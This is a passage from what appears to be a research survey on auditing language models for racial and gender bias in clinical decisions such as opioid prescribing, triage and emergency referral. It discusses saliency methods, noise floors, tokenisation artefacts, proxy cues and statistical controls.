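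A clinical version would be fairly easy to build. An auditor could train one copy of an open model to recommend fewer opioids when the note contains "Black", train another on the same notes without that rule, and check which scoring methods distinguish the copies. The planted effect should be small, because a method that detects a large effect could easily miss a realistic one. Bastings and colleagues planted tokens that decided the label on their own, whereas a realistic demographic effect might lower the probability of recommending an opioid from 0.80 to 0.77.

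### Is there a difference to explain?

An auditor should check that a demographic difference exists before trying to explain it. A large audit that Young and Matthews ran in November 2026 found no reliable difference in pain treatment. It covered 17 models in 24 configurations, some of them the same model with written reasoning switched on or off. All of them answered the fracture case and five other new cases, and most also answered the Q-Pain cases. The patient had one of eight combinations of race and sex, which the prompt either stated or suggested through a name.

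Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons between each group and white men on the same cases. Twenty-five had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after a correction that limits the share of false positives among the findings. When the researchers corrected only for the seven comparisons within each test of one model, six differences remained significant, all favouring Black patients. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men 10 percentage points more often than to white men.

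The recommended dose varied far more between models than between patients. On the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 6% of responses, and Llama 3.2 3B did so in 93%. The same Gemma model recommended that dose about 25 percentage points more often when a commercial service ran it at higher numerical precision, although the software and prompt template also differed. In this task, a hospital's choice of model could affect a patient's dose more than the patient's race does.

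The study's evidence on pain ratings is stronger than its evidence on opioids. The rating results rule out a one-point gap on the ten-point scale in every comparison, and a quarter-point gap in nearly all the Q-Pain comparisons. For opioids, the first part of the study, with four models and six cases, could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. On the Q-Pain cases, differences of up to about 16 points remained possible in the least certain comparisons. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on Q-Pain also offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, which left little room for another group to be offered one more often.

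These limits help reconcile Young and Matthews' results with those of Ahsan and Wallace, who found racial gaps of up to 0.20 in log-odds on Q-Pain. Gaps that small would be undetectable in most of Young and Matthews' opioid comparisons. Both results can be right, since Ahsan and Wallace measured log-odds while Young and Matthews counted sampled answers.

In the study's pilot, the case stated the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it, two of the four in every response. An audit built on such notes would find equal treatment because the models made no assessment of their own. The choice of names also affected the results. Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than everyone else's, but nearly all of the gap came from one of the two names used for white men, Greg Baker. With the other name, Todd Walsh, as the comparison, the average gap fell from 0.13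 points to 0.01.

The results may not carry over to hospital use. Young and Matthews used one prompt wording and required short answers in a fixed format. A language model helped draft the six new cases, and no clinician reviewed them. The commercial models were smaller ones such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers also wrote their hypotheses for the first part after seeing its results, so they describe the work as exploratory.

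### Gender swaps in triage

The same two researchers had found much larger effects in emergency triage, where staff decide how urgently each patient needs care. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) built vignettes from the records of a Boston emergency department and asked five models to assign each vignette one of five urgency levels. It then changed the patient's gender, and the first name to match, in 9,346 vignettes. The urgency level differed between the two versions in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between.

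A changed answer can disadvantage either women or men. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the less urgent level to the woman 2.15 times as often as to the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Nemotron, which changed its answer most often, slightly disadvantaged men, with a ratio of 0.92. Two models were close to even. Large saliency scores on the gender word could be equally common in DeepSeek and Nemotron, even though DeepSeek clearly disadvantaged women and Nemotron did not.

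Young and Matthews also changed the gender word without changing the name. DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57, so the word alone produced much of the effect. Gemini's fell to 1.00, so its tendency to rate women as less urgent appeared only when the name and gender changed together. A score for "woman" alone would be a poor guide to Gemini's bias.

*EQUITRIAGE* cites a study by Guerra-Adames and colleagues that found a smaller effect in the same direction. The study used data from more than 150,000 admissions to Bordeaux University Hospital and found that identical cases received a less severe triage score about 2.1% more often when the patient was a woman.

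The pain and triage studies don't contradict each other. They used different tasks, different kinds of answer and mostly different models, and *EQUITRIAGE* tested gender swaps but not race swaps. A null result for opioids is therefore weak evidence about triage, even for a hospital that uses one model for both.

### The noise floor

A 9.9% rate of changed answers is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model changes its answer when the patient stays the same. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (*Instability Floors*, 2026) measured this baseline rate, or noise floor, for models working through a simulated emergency visit, from triage to prescribing. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each, unchanged, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions.

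Their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, gave differing answers in 8.7% of pairs. The rate was 2.2% for sending the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The second rate may partly reflect a vague question, because the prompt gave no criteria for when to be cautious. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% for Qwen3 4B to 23.7% for Phi-3 Mini, and neither size nor maker explained the order.

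The main model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision, so most of the noise came from nearly balanced cases. The figures for individual decisions are uncertain because there were only 16 cases, and an auditor should measure the noise floor for the system under test instead of using these figures.

It would be natural to conclude that a model is fair if swapping the patient's group changes its answer no more often than rerunning the prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. For a yes-or-no decision on one case, with one answer sampled for each patient:

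expected rate of changed answers = average of the two noise floors + (difference in probability)²

In the invented fracture example, the probability of "yes" is 0.80 for the white woman and 0.70 for the Black woman. Two answers for the white woman will disagree 2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 32% of the time, and two answers for the Black woman will disagree 2 × 0.70 × 0.30 = 42% of the time. The average is 37%. Swapping the patient changes the answer 38% of the time, only one percentage point more, because the difference in probability adds only its square, 0.10² = 0.01. The ten-point gap in treatment is therefore hard to distinguish from random variation between answers.

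Measuring the floor for only one patient makes the problem worse, because the result then depends on which patient is measured. The swap appears to add six points against the white woman's floor of 32%, but appears to make the model more consistent against the Black woman's 42%.

The direction of the changes is much more informative. If these probabilities held for 400 similar cases, about 152 answers would change. Only the white woman would get the opioid in 96 of them, and only the Black woman in 56. An unbiased model would split them about evenly and would produce a split as uneven as 96 to 56 less than 0.2% of the time. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no data, makes this comparison and needs only one answer per patient in each case. It can still miss bias in a model that favours one group in some cases and the other group in others.

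In the pain study, Young and Matthews found that changing the patient's identity typically changed answers 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt. By the formula, a seven-point shift in the probability of a "yes" in every case would produce a difference this small for a yes-or-no decision. Their paired estimates of each group's advantage or disadvantage are therefore better evidence of equal treatment than the similar rates of changed answers.

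An auditor can reduce the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, to zero. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests, this removed all disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four models they ran on their own computer, and most of it in the fourth. For a model on a commercial service, answers still differed in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority of five answers removed 39% of the main model's noise at ordinary settings. But both methods can hide a demographic difference along with the noise, so comparing log-odds is better when they are available.

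### When the patient's gender is medically relevant

A difference that is real and well above the noise may still be good medicine. Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three commercial models the same complaint in the patient's own words: two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision, nausea most mornings and spots before the eyes. Only the stated age and gender varied. Wong ran each version 30 times per model and recorded how often the model sent the patient to the emergency room:

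| Patient | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 25 | 23.3% | 96.7% | 66.7% |
| Woman, 25 | 0% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Man, 38 | 33.3% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Woman, 38 | 0% | 100% | 73.3% |
| Gender not stated, 38 | 16.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Man, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Woman, 65 | 90.0% | 100% | 100% |

For Claude, replacing "man" with "woman" at age 25 reduced emergency referrals from 29 out of 30 to 2 out of 30. At 65, gender made no difference in any of the models.

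The version without a gender lets us compare removing a word with swapping it, as in the toy functions. With GPT-5.4-mini and a 38-year-old patient, adding "woman" lowered the referral rate by 26.7 percentage points, and adding "man" lowered it by 6.7. The woman's rate was therefore 20 points below the man's, and the effect of removing "woman" would overstate that gap by a third. With 30 runs each, the 20-point gap is uncertain (p = 0.08).

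Wong attributes the lower urgency to a different diagnosis. The models often diagnosed young women with idiopathic intracranial hypertension (IIH), which is raised pressure around the brain with no identifiable cause. For men, they were more likely to consider a tumour or another mass. IIH is five to nine times as common in women as in men. It mostly affects women of childbearing age, which would explain why the gap disappeared at 65.

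The diagnosis doesn't fully explain the referrals. Gemini also diagnosed IIH in 77% of the runs for 25-year-old men, and it mentioned a mass in 87% of the runs for 25-year-old women, yet it never sent the women to the emergency room. Claude diagnosed IIH in 87% of its runs for 38-year-old women and sent all of them. Wong observed the diagnosis and the referral together but didn't intervene on either. Giving the models a fixed diagnosis and then swapping the gender would show how much of gender's effect on referral passes through the diagnosis.

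It is sound medicine to use gender to estimate the likelihood of IIH, but using it to lower the urgency is much harder to defend if Wong is right that both possibilities need urgent investigation, since untreated IIH can cause permanent vision loss. However, Wong didn't compare the models with clinicians, and acknowledges that the study can't establish whether the men's or the women's referral rate was closer to correct. Some of the answers that recommended a doctor's appointment also called for urgent evaluation. The evidence is strong that gender changed the answer to this one description of symptoms, but whether the change was wrong depends on a medical judgement about urgency.

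A heat map can't supply that judgement. An auditor could score "woman" with the diagnosis as the target, then with the referral, and get a high score both times. The first score could reflect correct use of medical statistics and the second a dangerous mistake. The referral score might also be low, because the instructions listed the diagnosis before the action. If the model wrote its answer in that order, "idiopathic intracranial hypertension" was already in the text when it generated the referral.

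Some medical questions can't be answered correctly without the descriptor. Doctors commonly diagnose anaemia when haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is below 13 grams per decilitre in men or 12 in women. A reading of 12.5 indicates anaemia in a man but not in a woman, so a model that gave both the same answer would be wrong about one of them.

If men and women in a set of records were anaemic equally often, gender alone would have no statistical association with the diagnosis, but the model would still need it to interpret the reading. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients among the methods that give these variables non-zero scores, and treats this as a flaw. An auditor would be right to conclude from such a score that the model uses the patient's gender, but wrong to take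 it as a sign of prejudice.

Clinicians therefore have to decide which differences are acceptable, preferably before anyone runs the model. *EQUITRIAGE* left 22 cases out of its gender swaps because the complaint was linked to the patient's sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues' software includes a predefined list of combinations of patient group and medical task where a difference in one direction would be clinically defensible. It also has a measure that counts a changed answer only if both answers are within a range clinicians consider acceptable, which separates demographic bias from ordinary medical error.

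That measure is not yet usable. One geriatrician has reviewed four draft ranges, two of them outside her specialty, but the researchers don't count her review as final approval. The software will not calculate the measure until clinicians have approved the ranges.

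## Can scores be compared between ethnicities and genders?

On the JAMA diagnostic cases, "black" scored −0.60 for GPT-4 Turbo and "white" scored −0.32. To safely conclude from such scores that the model gives more weight to race when the patient is Black, an auditor needs a scoring method that is equally accurate for both groups and gives the same score to words with the same influence.

### Are explanations equally good for men and women?

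Dhaini and colleagues tested the first condition for gender. They used plain gradients, integrated gradients, versions of both multiplied by the input, SHAP, and LIME. They applied these methods to BERT, TinyBERT, RoBERTa-large, GPT-2, and FairBERTa, a version of BERT whose developers tried to reduce gender bias.

They used three sources of text. GECO contains 1,610 pairs such as "She takes her to a hospital" and "He takes her to a hospital", and the model identifies the gender. Stereotypes contains 1,675 pairs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model decides whether each sentence expresses a stereotype. COMPAS contains the unpaired criminal records of 1,175 women and 4,997 men, which the team turned into short texts for predicting reoffending.

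The team judged the explanations on three properties:

| Property | Measure | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Comprehensiveness | How far the model's probability falls without the highest-scoring words |
| Faithfulness | Sufficiency | How far it falls when only those words remain |
| Complexity | Sparsity | The share of words with a score above 0.1 in size |
| Complexity | Gini index | How far a few words dominate the scores |
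| Robustness | Sensitivity | The largest change in the scores that a slight change to the input can cause |

They also used "soft" versions of the faithfulness measures, which blank out part of each word's embedding instead of deleting the word.

Of 5,040 comparisons between male and female texts, 3,647 (72%) were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about 252. In 55% of the comparisons, the gap was also at least 0.2 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a gap of 0.2 means that a random text from the higher-scoring gender scores above a random text from the other about 56% of the time. The share of gaps at least this large ranged from 49% for integrated gradients to 60% for integrated gradients multiplied by the input.

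Some gaps were much larger. With BERT on GECO, gradient explanations were more comprehensive for female sentences by an average of 1.68 standard deviations. On COMPAS, where gender matters less to the task, BERT's gaps ranged from 0.31 to 0.45 across the six methods, also in favour of women. These averages seem to include only the significant runs, which would inflate them.

Dhaini and colleagues argue that the gaps come partly from the explanation methods themselves, not only from biased training data. In GECO, the male and female sentences are identical apart from the gendered words, so no other word can predict the label. When the team trained BERT and GPT-2 from random starting weights on GECO alone, more than 80% of the comparisons were still significant.

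A model trained on balanced data can still rely on words for only one gender. Suppose it learns to answer "female" if it finds "she" or "her", and "male" otherwise. It classifies both genders correctly, but deleting "she" changes its answer and deleting "he" does not. Comprehensiveness will then be high for women and near zero for men, even with a perfect explanation method.

The variation between training runs fits this account, because a method with a built-in gender bias should favour the same gender in every run. For GPT-2 on the version of GECO where the task concerns the subject's gender, the gradient method had a significant gap in soft comprehensiveness in all five runs. The average gap was 0.29 with a standard deviation of 3.90, which is possible only if some runs strongly favoured men and others women.

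The 5,040 comparisons also provide less evidence than 5,040 independent ones would. On Stereotypes, the five runs often had the same effect size to two decimal places, so they were probably near-copies of one model. RoBERTa appears to have given every COMPAS record the same prediction, which weakens the team's suggestion that larger models may have smaller gaps.

The women and men in COMPAS also differ in more than gender. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) shows how much such differences can matter for explanations that language models write in prose. These explanations were mostly less faithful for women and young employees, but changing the stated gender or age hardly affected the gap, because the other facts in each record caused it.

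Whatever their cause, the gaps make it harder for an auditor to compare scores between groups. If the scores for female patients are less faithful than those for male patients, a lower score on "woman" than on "man" may reflect a worse explanation rather than less influence on the model's output.

### Sentences with a known correct explanation

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Dox and colleagues, 2026) uses the GECO dataset to check whether scores fall on the right words. The dataset contains male, female and non-binary versions of sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of popular books. In one set, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a harder set, only the words for the subject change, so the aunt remains an aunt. Only the changed words vary with the label, so they are the correct explanation.

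Their measure, mass accuracy, is the share of the total score that falls on those words. If 90% falls on "She" and none on "her", mass accuracy is still 0.9, because a model may need only one of the two.

Most methods scored below 0.25 on the harder set, so over three-quarters of the total attribution went to words that carried no information about the label. Scores on the easier set were often above 0.25. Integrated gradients consistently did best against random scores on BERT, and LIME and Gradient SHAP, a gradient-based approximation of Shapley values, also did well. None of them matched a simple statistic that measures how each word varies with the label without using the model.

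Wilming and colleagues then trained different parts of BERT:

| Parts trained | Accuracy, easier set | Accuracy, harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 98.7% | 90.2% |
| Final layer and new embeddings | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Final layer and existing embeddings | 99.8% | 97.4% |
| Final layer, existing embeddings and attention | 99.7% | 98.8% |

On the easier set, all four models were almost equally accurate, but the explanations recovered the gendered words best in the two middle versions. A one-layer model trained only on GECO did even better, and input times gradient came close to the simple statistic.

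Wilming and colleagues conclude that gender bias in BERT's original embeddings distorts the scores. This is plausible, but the last version also updated the embeddings and did worse than the middle two. Alternatively, training the embeddings while the attention layers stay fixed may force the model to store the answer in the embeddings of the gendered words, where saliency methods can easily find it.

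Low mass accuracy can also reflect a biased model rather than a bad method. If BERT used "kitchen" as evidence of a woman, a faithful method would highlight "kitchen" and score lower for it. The main results combine the three versions of each sentence, so they don't show whether the methods identify "she" more reliably than "he".

### Descriptors with different numbers of tokens

Even an accurate method can give unequal scores to two descriptors that the model treats alike. One reason is that they may split into different numbers of tokens. Suppose the two pieces of "African American" score 0.3 each and "white" scores 0.4:

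| Way of combining the pieces | "African American" | "white" | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 0.4 | "African American" |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.4 | "white" |

Wilming and colleagues add the scores of a word's pieces, while *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) averages them. Two auditors with the same scores for the pieces could therefore report opposite findings.

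Summing the token scores is the better choice for integrated gradients and Shapley values, but the total can still depend on how many tokens the descriptor has. Suppose a model recommends the opioid only if the note contains both severe pain and the complete descriptor. If the descriptor is one token, it and pain each get a Shapley value of 0.5. If it is two tokens, pain and both tokens are equally necessary, so each gets 0.33 and the descriptor's total is 0.67. The descriptor's score is a third higher, even though the model's rule is the same.

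This happens because a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values, as *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* (2021) explains. Scoring the whole descriptor as one unit fixes the example, but the other words need to be treated consistently too. In *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, Mohammadi (2024) asked a model to choose between flights. The prices and travel times received a median of 19.1% of the credit when he scored every word separately, and more when he grouped words into larger units.

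Repeated words cause a similar distortion. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) warns that adding up a word's scores over all its occurrences favours frequent words, even irrelevant ones such as "the", because small random scores accumulate. If a note contains "she" six times and "Black" once, gender can seem more influential than race merely because English repeats it in pronouns.

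Names are a particular risk because their tokenisation varies with race and gender. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked first names from Florida voter records against 12 tokenisers. Among 7,469 fairly common names, 64.8% of those associated with white men were a single token in at least one tokeniser, compared with 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Frequency and length explained only part of the racial gap.

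The number of tokens in a name may also affect the model itself. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) tested BERT on questions about everyday social situations, using 686 names. Race, gender and the number of tokens were each associated with different behaviour when the other two were held constant, though the results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were weaker. A higher score on a Black woman's name could therefore be accurate but partly due to how the tokeniser split the name.

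Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's response to a clinical prompt. They paired single-token names with similar two- or three-token names associated with the same race and gender. In the middle layers of three models, words of concern such as "worried" and "ill" were about 2.2 percentage points more probable on average with single-token names. The difference had reversed by the final layer, so a gap inside a model may not appear in its answer.

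### Rare words, baselines and the unstated "white"

Rarer, more informative words also tend to have longer embeddings. For this reason, *NormXLogit* (2024), drawing on *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (2022), uses embedding length as a sign of a word's importance. "Hispanic" is rarer than "white", so its embedding may well be longer.

If two words have the same gradient and their embeddings point in the same direction, input times gradient gives a larger score to the word with the longer embedding. This is correct in a linear model, where the longer embedding changes the output more. But language models repeatedly rescale the numbers at each position, which can cancel the difference in length. If it cancels completely and one word's embedding is exactly twice the other's, the two words produce identical outputs. The gradient for the word with the longer embedding is then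 half as large, so the plain gradient method gives that word half the score.

*Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024), by contrast, found that gradients during training were larger for rarer tokens. An auditor therefore can't assume that a rare descriptor's score is always too high or always too low.

With integrated gradients, the baseline may be closer to one group's word than to the other's. Suppose the log-odds rise by 1 for each unit of one embedding dimension, whose value is 1 for "Black" and 3 for "white". A baseline of 0 gives scores of 1 and 3, and a baseline of 4 gives −3 and −1. The word with the larger absolute score is "white" with the first baseline and "Black" with the second. The signed difference is 2 in both cases, which is another reason to keep the signs.

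*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) notes that the embedding of a padding token, which fills unused space, is untrained and could lie close to some words and far from others. It recommends using BERT's mask token as the baseline, because the model has learned to treat it as a missing word. In *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024), a baseline of 50 mask tokens produced an output of 0.08, and one of 50 padding tokens produced 0.69. Most chatbots have no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that models that generate text from left to right have not learned to read either padding or an all-zero embedding as missing information.

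The choice of baseline may matter less for other purposes. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found that several baselines did about equally well on tests that remove or keep the highest-scoring words. However, these tests could miss a shift between two descriptors.

Ordinary medical notes can make scores harder to compare than templates do, because clinicians may state race more often for some groups than for others. *Differential Documentation of Race in the First Line of the History* (Balderston, Gertz and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of patients admitted with six conditions, including pneumonia and sickle cell crisis, for racial differences in whether the opening line stated the patient's race. If clinicians usually leave out "white", a model may respond to a note with no race word as it would to one with "white".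 In the fracture example, the log-odds would then be 1.386 in both cases. Occlusion would give "white" a score of 0 and "Black" a score of −0.539. Race would appear to matter only for Black patients, although swapping the two words shows a single difference between the groups.

Real clinical notes that omit "white" have no race word to score. Notes that include it may be unusual in other ways, so comparing them with notes that say "Black" mixes the effect of race with the effect of the clinician's reason for mentioning it.

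### Controls for a comparison between groups

Counterfactual pairs remove differences in the rest of the note, and the statistical test should use the pairing. Dhaini and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the male and female texts as unrelated. If "woman" scores 0.05 higher than "man" in every case but scores vary widely between cases, that test could miss the difference, while a paired test would detect it easily. Pairing doesn't help with token counts, embedding lengths or baselines, because those differ within every pair.

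Using several wordings for each group shows whether a result depends on one word. An auditor could try "Black" and "African American" against "white" and "Caucasian", or use names with the same number of tokens. Synonyms for a group are never exact, though, and "Caucasian" may sound older or more formal. The wording of the rest of the prompt matters too. Mohammadi added "only" before the cheaper flight's price in 1,024 versions of the same question. The probability of choosing that flight fell in 429 versions, rose in 347 and stayed the same in 248, so testing only one version could have led to any of the three conclusions.

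Neutral control words help show how much of a gap in scores comes from the form of the words. An auditor can put one-token and two-token words unrelated to race in the descriptor's position and compare their scores. If these scores differ as much as the descriptors' do, the number of tokens could explain the whole gap. Even a large effect from a descriptor also needs to be compared with the effect of layout changes. In Mohammadi's tests, five blank lines lowered one model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593.

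Nayeem and Rafiei estimated the artefact as the average gap between single-token names and names split into several tokens on 100 pairs, then subtracted it from the gap on 100 new pairs. The clinical gap fell from 0.059 to −0.007 on their weighted scale. An auditor could correct saliency scores the same way, although no neutral word will match a descriptor in length, frequency and every association except race.

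A random-label check tests whether the gap between two groups is larger than an arbitrary grouping would produce. An and Rudinger pooled the names from two groups, divided them at random 10,000 times and checked how often the random groups were as easy to tell apart as the real ones. For descriptors, the number of different words limits this test, however many notes the auditor has. Three words per group can be divided in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Four words per group can be divided in 70 ways, which lowers the minimum to 0.029. With only "Black" and "white", the check is impossible. Shuffling the labels within each pair of notes gives many more arrangements, but it tests only whether the two words score differently, so a difference caused by tokenisation would also pass.

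Correcting for multiple comparisons makes the shortage of words worse, because a stricter threshold requires more words per group. Comparing eight patient groups in pairs with six saliency methods gives 168 tests, of which about eight would be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0003, and a random-label check needs at least eight words per group to reach it. There are enough names for this but probably not enough race words, so it is better to choose one method and one comparison in advance. The correction protects only against chance differences, so it doesn't remove a gap caused by tokenisation, which is systematic and becomes more statistically significant as more notes are scored.

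An auditor with access to the weights could also measure the artefact directly by fine-tuning a copy of the model until swapping "Black" and "white" no longer changes its answers. Any gap that remains between the two words' scores in the copy can't reflect a demographic difference. If the original model's gap is no larger, the scores aren't evidence that it treats the two groups differently.

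## What happens when the influence runs through other words?

An auditor who scores only the patient descriptor can miss bias that reaches the answer through other words. A note may contain proxy cues (words that suggest a patient's group without stating it), such as a name or a request for an interpreter. The model may also write several sentences of reasoning before it answers. The answer then depends mainly on those sentences, so the descriptor can score low even if it led the model to write them.

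### Direct and indirect mentions of race

In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao tested whether language models process proxy cues the same way as direct statements of race, using 17,281 annotated sentences from MIMIC-III hospital notes. A direct statement might be "42 yo AA female", where AA stands for African American, and a proxy cue might be a remark that the patient needed a Spanish interpreter.

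The team trained separate probes for direct and indirect mentions to predict from a model's final layer whether the patient was white, Black or Asian. Across Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probes were right 90% to 94% of the time with direct mentions and 76% to 82% with indirect ones. The team then searched the last four MLP layers for neurons whose output aligned with a probe's direction, and kept those that promoted words associated with the group.

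Neurons found with the direct probes mostly promoted words such as "Asian", "African" and "Black". Those found with the indirect probes tended to promote words related to countries and languages. For white patients, these words included "Russian" and "Moscow" in all three models, because Russian was the most common language mentioned for white patients in this dataset. Both kinds of probe found some of the same neurons, such as one in Llama that promoted "China" and "Beijing", so the two kinds of cue overlap only partly inside the models.

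The team next asked the models to guess each patient's race from sentences that contained only indirect cues:

| Model | Errors | Most common error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 413 | White patient labelled Asian (395) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36 | White patient labelled Asian (27) |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | White patient labelled Black (16) |

For the sentences the models got wrong, the team suppressed the neurons by forcing them to strongly negative values. Suppressing the "direct" neurons eliminated the most common wrong label in all three models. At the mildest setting, Qwen gave the right answer every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Suppressing the "indirect" neurons left some wrong answers. In Llama, the indirect neurons for Asian patients were more active than the direct ones, yet suppressing them had less effect. Hu, Li and Gao suggest that proxy cues act through several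 parts of the network, so others compensate when one group of neurons is suppressed.

These results are better evidence of how the model names a patient's race than of how it makes clinical decisions. Suppressing neurons that promote the word "Asian" just before the output would make that answer less likely, whatever the model had inferred. With one of three options ruled out, guessing would be right half the time. The team did not test whether the same neurons affect diagnosis or treatment.

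### Notes with the race words removed

Models can predict a patient's race from clinical notes better than chance even after explicit race words are removed. In *Write It Like You See It* (2022), Adam, Yang and colleagues removed "Black", "African-American", "Caucasian" and similar words from nursing notes on nearly 58,000 patients in Boston and New York, then trained models to predict whether each patient had identified as Black or white. The best model had an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random Black patient as more likely to be Black than a random white patient, so 0.5 is chance.

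Some of the most predictive words, such as "sickle" and "asthma", refer to conditions that are more common in Black patients. Others reflected how nurses wrote. Mentions of reddened or bruised skin strongly predicted that a patient was white, although nurses should record it for everyone. Among married women in Boston, the notes mentioned a husband for 64% of white patients and 50% of Black patients. After the team removed the 25 most predictive words for each race, the AUC was still 0.73.

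Physicians could not do the same. When the team showed 42 of them ten of the Boston notes each, they identified the patient's race correctly 54% of the time and described about three-quarters of their answers as complete guesses. This supports Adam and colleagues' main argument about saliency, which is that even if a heatmap showed exactly which words a model used, a clinician might not realise that those words conveyed race. It doesn't prove that the model was better than the physicians on those notes, because the team had chosen four that the model got right, four that it got wrong and two that it was unsure about.

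The team also ran a simulation using real notes without race words. They invented a treatment that eligible white patients received more often than eligible Black patients, then trained a simple word-count model to copy these biased decisions. The model reproduced part of the gap. Its recommendations differed by about 3 percentage points when the gap in the training data was 10 points, and by nearly 10 points when the gap was 30. The simulation shows that the notes contain enough information to pass on a bias, but not that a current language model uses that information when prescribing.

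An effect like this would be hard to find with a saliency method because it is spread over so many words. Suppose that 40 words in a note each lower the log-odds of the opioid by 0.01. Together they lower the log-odds by 0.40, more than the 0.353 from "Black" in the earlier occlusion example. None of the 40 words' scores would stand out from the small scores that irrelevant words receive.

### Tone, typing and gender

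Proxy cues can also lie in how a patient writes. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues edited just over 200 patient messages without changing the medical facts. They had GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and Palmyra-Med respond to each version, then recorded whether the advice was to manage at home and whether it was to see a clinician. To allow for the noise floor, they subtracted the rate at which the advice changed when they reran the original message. These are the remaining differences in percentage points:

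| Change to the message | Home-care advice changed | Clinic advice changed | Wrongly switched to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| More dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| More uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

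The last column covers cases where the model newly recommended home care although a clinician had judged that the patient needed more.

Dramatic language, with added words such as "wow" and "really", changed the advice more than swapping the patient's gender did. Earlier research had linked both dramatic and uncertain language to women's writing, so a model that responds to tone could treat women and men differently even when the message contains no gender words. Llama 3 8B wrote the altered messages, so they may exaggerate how real patients write. The dramatic ones were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals.

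Adding extra spaces changed the home-care advice almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did, so the gender swap is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. Gourabathina and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the models are generally brittle, and they don't claim that any one edit reliably shifts advice in a particular direction. They did find that the edits harmed female patients more. With extra spaces, for example, the models' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher for women than for men.

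The team also removed the signs of gender and had each model guess whether the patient was a man or a woman. After several of the edits, the advice differed between patients the model guessed were women and those it guessed were men. This suggests that the models may respond to an inferred gender, but they may have based their guesses on the symptoms, in which case the medical problem could explain both the guess and the advice.

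A follow-up study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), reports that changes in gender and style affect language models more than human readers, who were 36 medical students. The study compared them using mutual information, which measures how well the decision on the original message predicts the decision on the edited one. But mutual information is necessarily low when a decision hardly varies. Even if no edit ever changes the answer, the maximum score is 0.10 for a model that recommends home care in 2% of cases, compared with 0.69 for a reader who recommends it in half. The models almost never recommended home care, so the comparison may make them look less stable than they were.

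### Attention on associated words

An attention map can look free of bias while the model still relies on a demographic group. *Discovering and Mitigating Indirect Bias in Attention-Based Model Explanations*, an anonymous manuscript, describes a hate-speech classifier trained not to rely on the word "Muslim". The classifier still labeled "people who bomb are not always the follower of quran" as hate speech. Its attention fell on "quran", although "not" and "always" should have led it to the opposite answer. An auditor who checked only the weight on "Muslim" would have found nothing, because the word is not in the sentence.

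The manuscript proposes a way to find such words without listing them in advance. The method trains a second model to predict the group from the text, then compares the words that receive the most attention in each model. If the hate-speech model attends to the same words as the group-predicting model, it may be using them as substitutes for the group. The overlap is the Jaccard index between the two models' top k% of words, and the final score is the area under the curve of that index as k varies.

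This score needs a reference point. If k runs from 0% to 100%, two unrelated rankings of a long text give an area of about 0.39, because any two sets of words overlap more as they grow. Two models' rankings may also overlap because both models attend heavily to punctuation, as BERT does. The formula as written adds up the attention each word gives out, which is the same for every word, so the method makes sense only if it adds up the attention each word receives instead. An auditor could still use a second model but replace attention with occlusion, removing together all the words that predict the group and measuring how far the answer changes.

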